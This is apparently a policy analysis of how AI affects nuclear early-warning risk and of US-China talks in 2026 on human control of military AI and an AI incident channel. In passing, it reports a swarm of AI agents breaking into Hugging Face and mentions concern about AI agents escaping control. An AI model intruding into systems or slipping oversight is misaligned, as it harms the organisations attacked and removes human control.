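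If each of the four chances is 90% and one alarm in ten causes a launch, the risk is about one in 31. Nobody knows which figures are more accurate. Even the lower estimate isn't negligible for a nuclear war. Neither estimate includes the added risk from a state, such as Russia, that can already launch on warning.

### Restraint by the AI leader

An AI leader could reduce the danger by leaving its rivals able to retaliate. A promise not to use AI for tracking missiles would do little to reassure them, because they could not verify it. Limits on weapons would be easier to verify.

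In the example where the enemy finds 90% of the mobile missiles, no warheads arrive on average after ride-out. If the enemy gave up its missile defences, 18 would arrive. If it kept them but had only enough warheads to aim one at each silo, 60 silo missiles would survive and 46 warheads would arrive. Either limit would work even if the enemy kept its AI. Satellites could help count interceptors and silos, but counting the warheads on each missile would require inspections.

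The AI leader would give up some protection against a deliberate attack or a war that deterrence failed to prevent. American governments have never been willing to abandon damage limitation altogether, and Golden Dome moves in the opposite direction. De-alerting some American missiles would be a smaller step, but it would not reassure a rival that feared conventional weapons or cyberattack.

A pledge not to attack nuclear command systems would address those fears more directly. A rival that trusted its communications could wait longer before firing and would have less reason to pre-delegate launch authority. Nobody could fully verify such a pledge, because software planted for spying can look much like software planted for sabotage. The AI leader would also have to give up a valuable part of its war plan. The pledge could still be useful if it led intelligence agencies to stay out of warning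 networks, where even an intrusion meant to do no harm could cause a frightening failure.

Each state can also protect its own command system without an agreement. It can separate nuclear communications from conventional ones and keep simple backups that do not share software with the main network. This protection would make early launch less necessary, but also easier.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

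In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* notes that little further cooperation followed. AI Frontiers argues that the agreement was easy because neither leader would ever have considered giving up that control. The agreement usefully rules out an automatic launch by a machine, but a human who believed a false alarm could still launch without breaking it, and it does not restrict AI in the systems that produce the alarms.

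Horowitz quotes an earlier, broader American promise, made in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. A similar promise from China and Russia would cover assessing a warning as well as ordering a launch, though each government could still decide how much the human had to check.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. At the leaders' Washington summit in September, the two governments announced the dialogue, which the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had already led a first round that month, and the two sides scheduled a second for 27 November. That round had not yet taken place when Caixin's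 *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) appeared on 24 November.

The dialogue has so far had little to do with nuclear warning. Bessent has mentioned AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also expects the two sides to share methods for testing AI models.

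The incident channel could still help prevent a war. In July a swarm of agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. If similar agents got into a Chinese warning network, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that the intrusion was an accident. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that news of any incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders. The two governments first have to agree on which incidents must be reported, and each needs a way to make its own companies report them.

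Beijing might not believe the explanation, since a real attacker would say the same thing. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) urges the two governments to make a habit of talking before a crisis. A record of honest reports about small incidents would make a report during a crisis more credible. Even so, the channel would be more useful during an intrusion that unfolds over hours than during a missile warning that leaves only minutes.

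Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both this and a weaker Chinese account, in which Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement after the talks included the agreement.

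TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a human would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. For a warning system, the equivalent question is whether an officer must examine the satellite and radar data independently or may accept the software's conclusion.

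Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow down. Washington tightened its controls on advanced chips days before the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent insists that American laboratories must keep their lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thought September's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

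Talks between the US and Chinese militaries may be a better place to discuss nuclear warning than a dialogue led by economic officials. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and their officers discussed safety at sea in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Horowitz suggests building on the maritime talks with an agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, to share information about military systems that use machine learning. He also proposes talks on keeping humans involved in early warning.

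These talks leave out Russia. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a three-way dialogue, but Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the main statement about nuclear war in their declaration repeats a pledge Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made in 1985.
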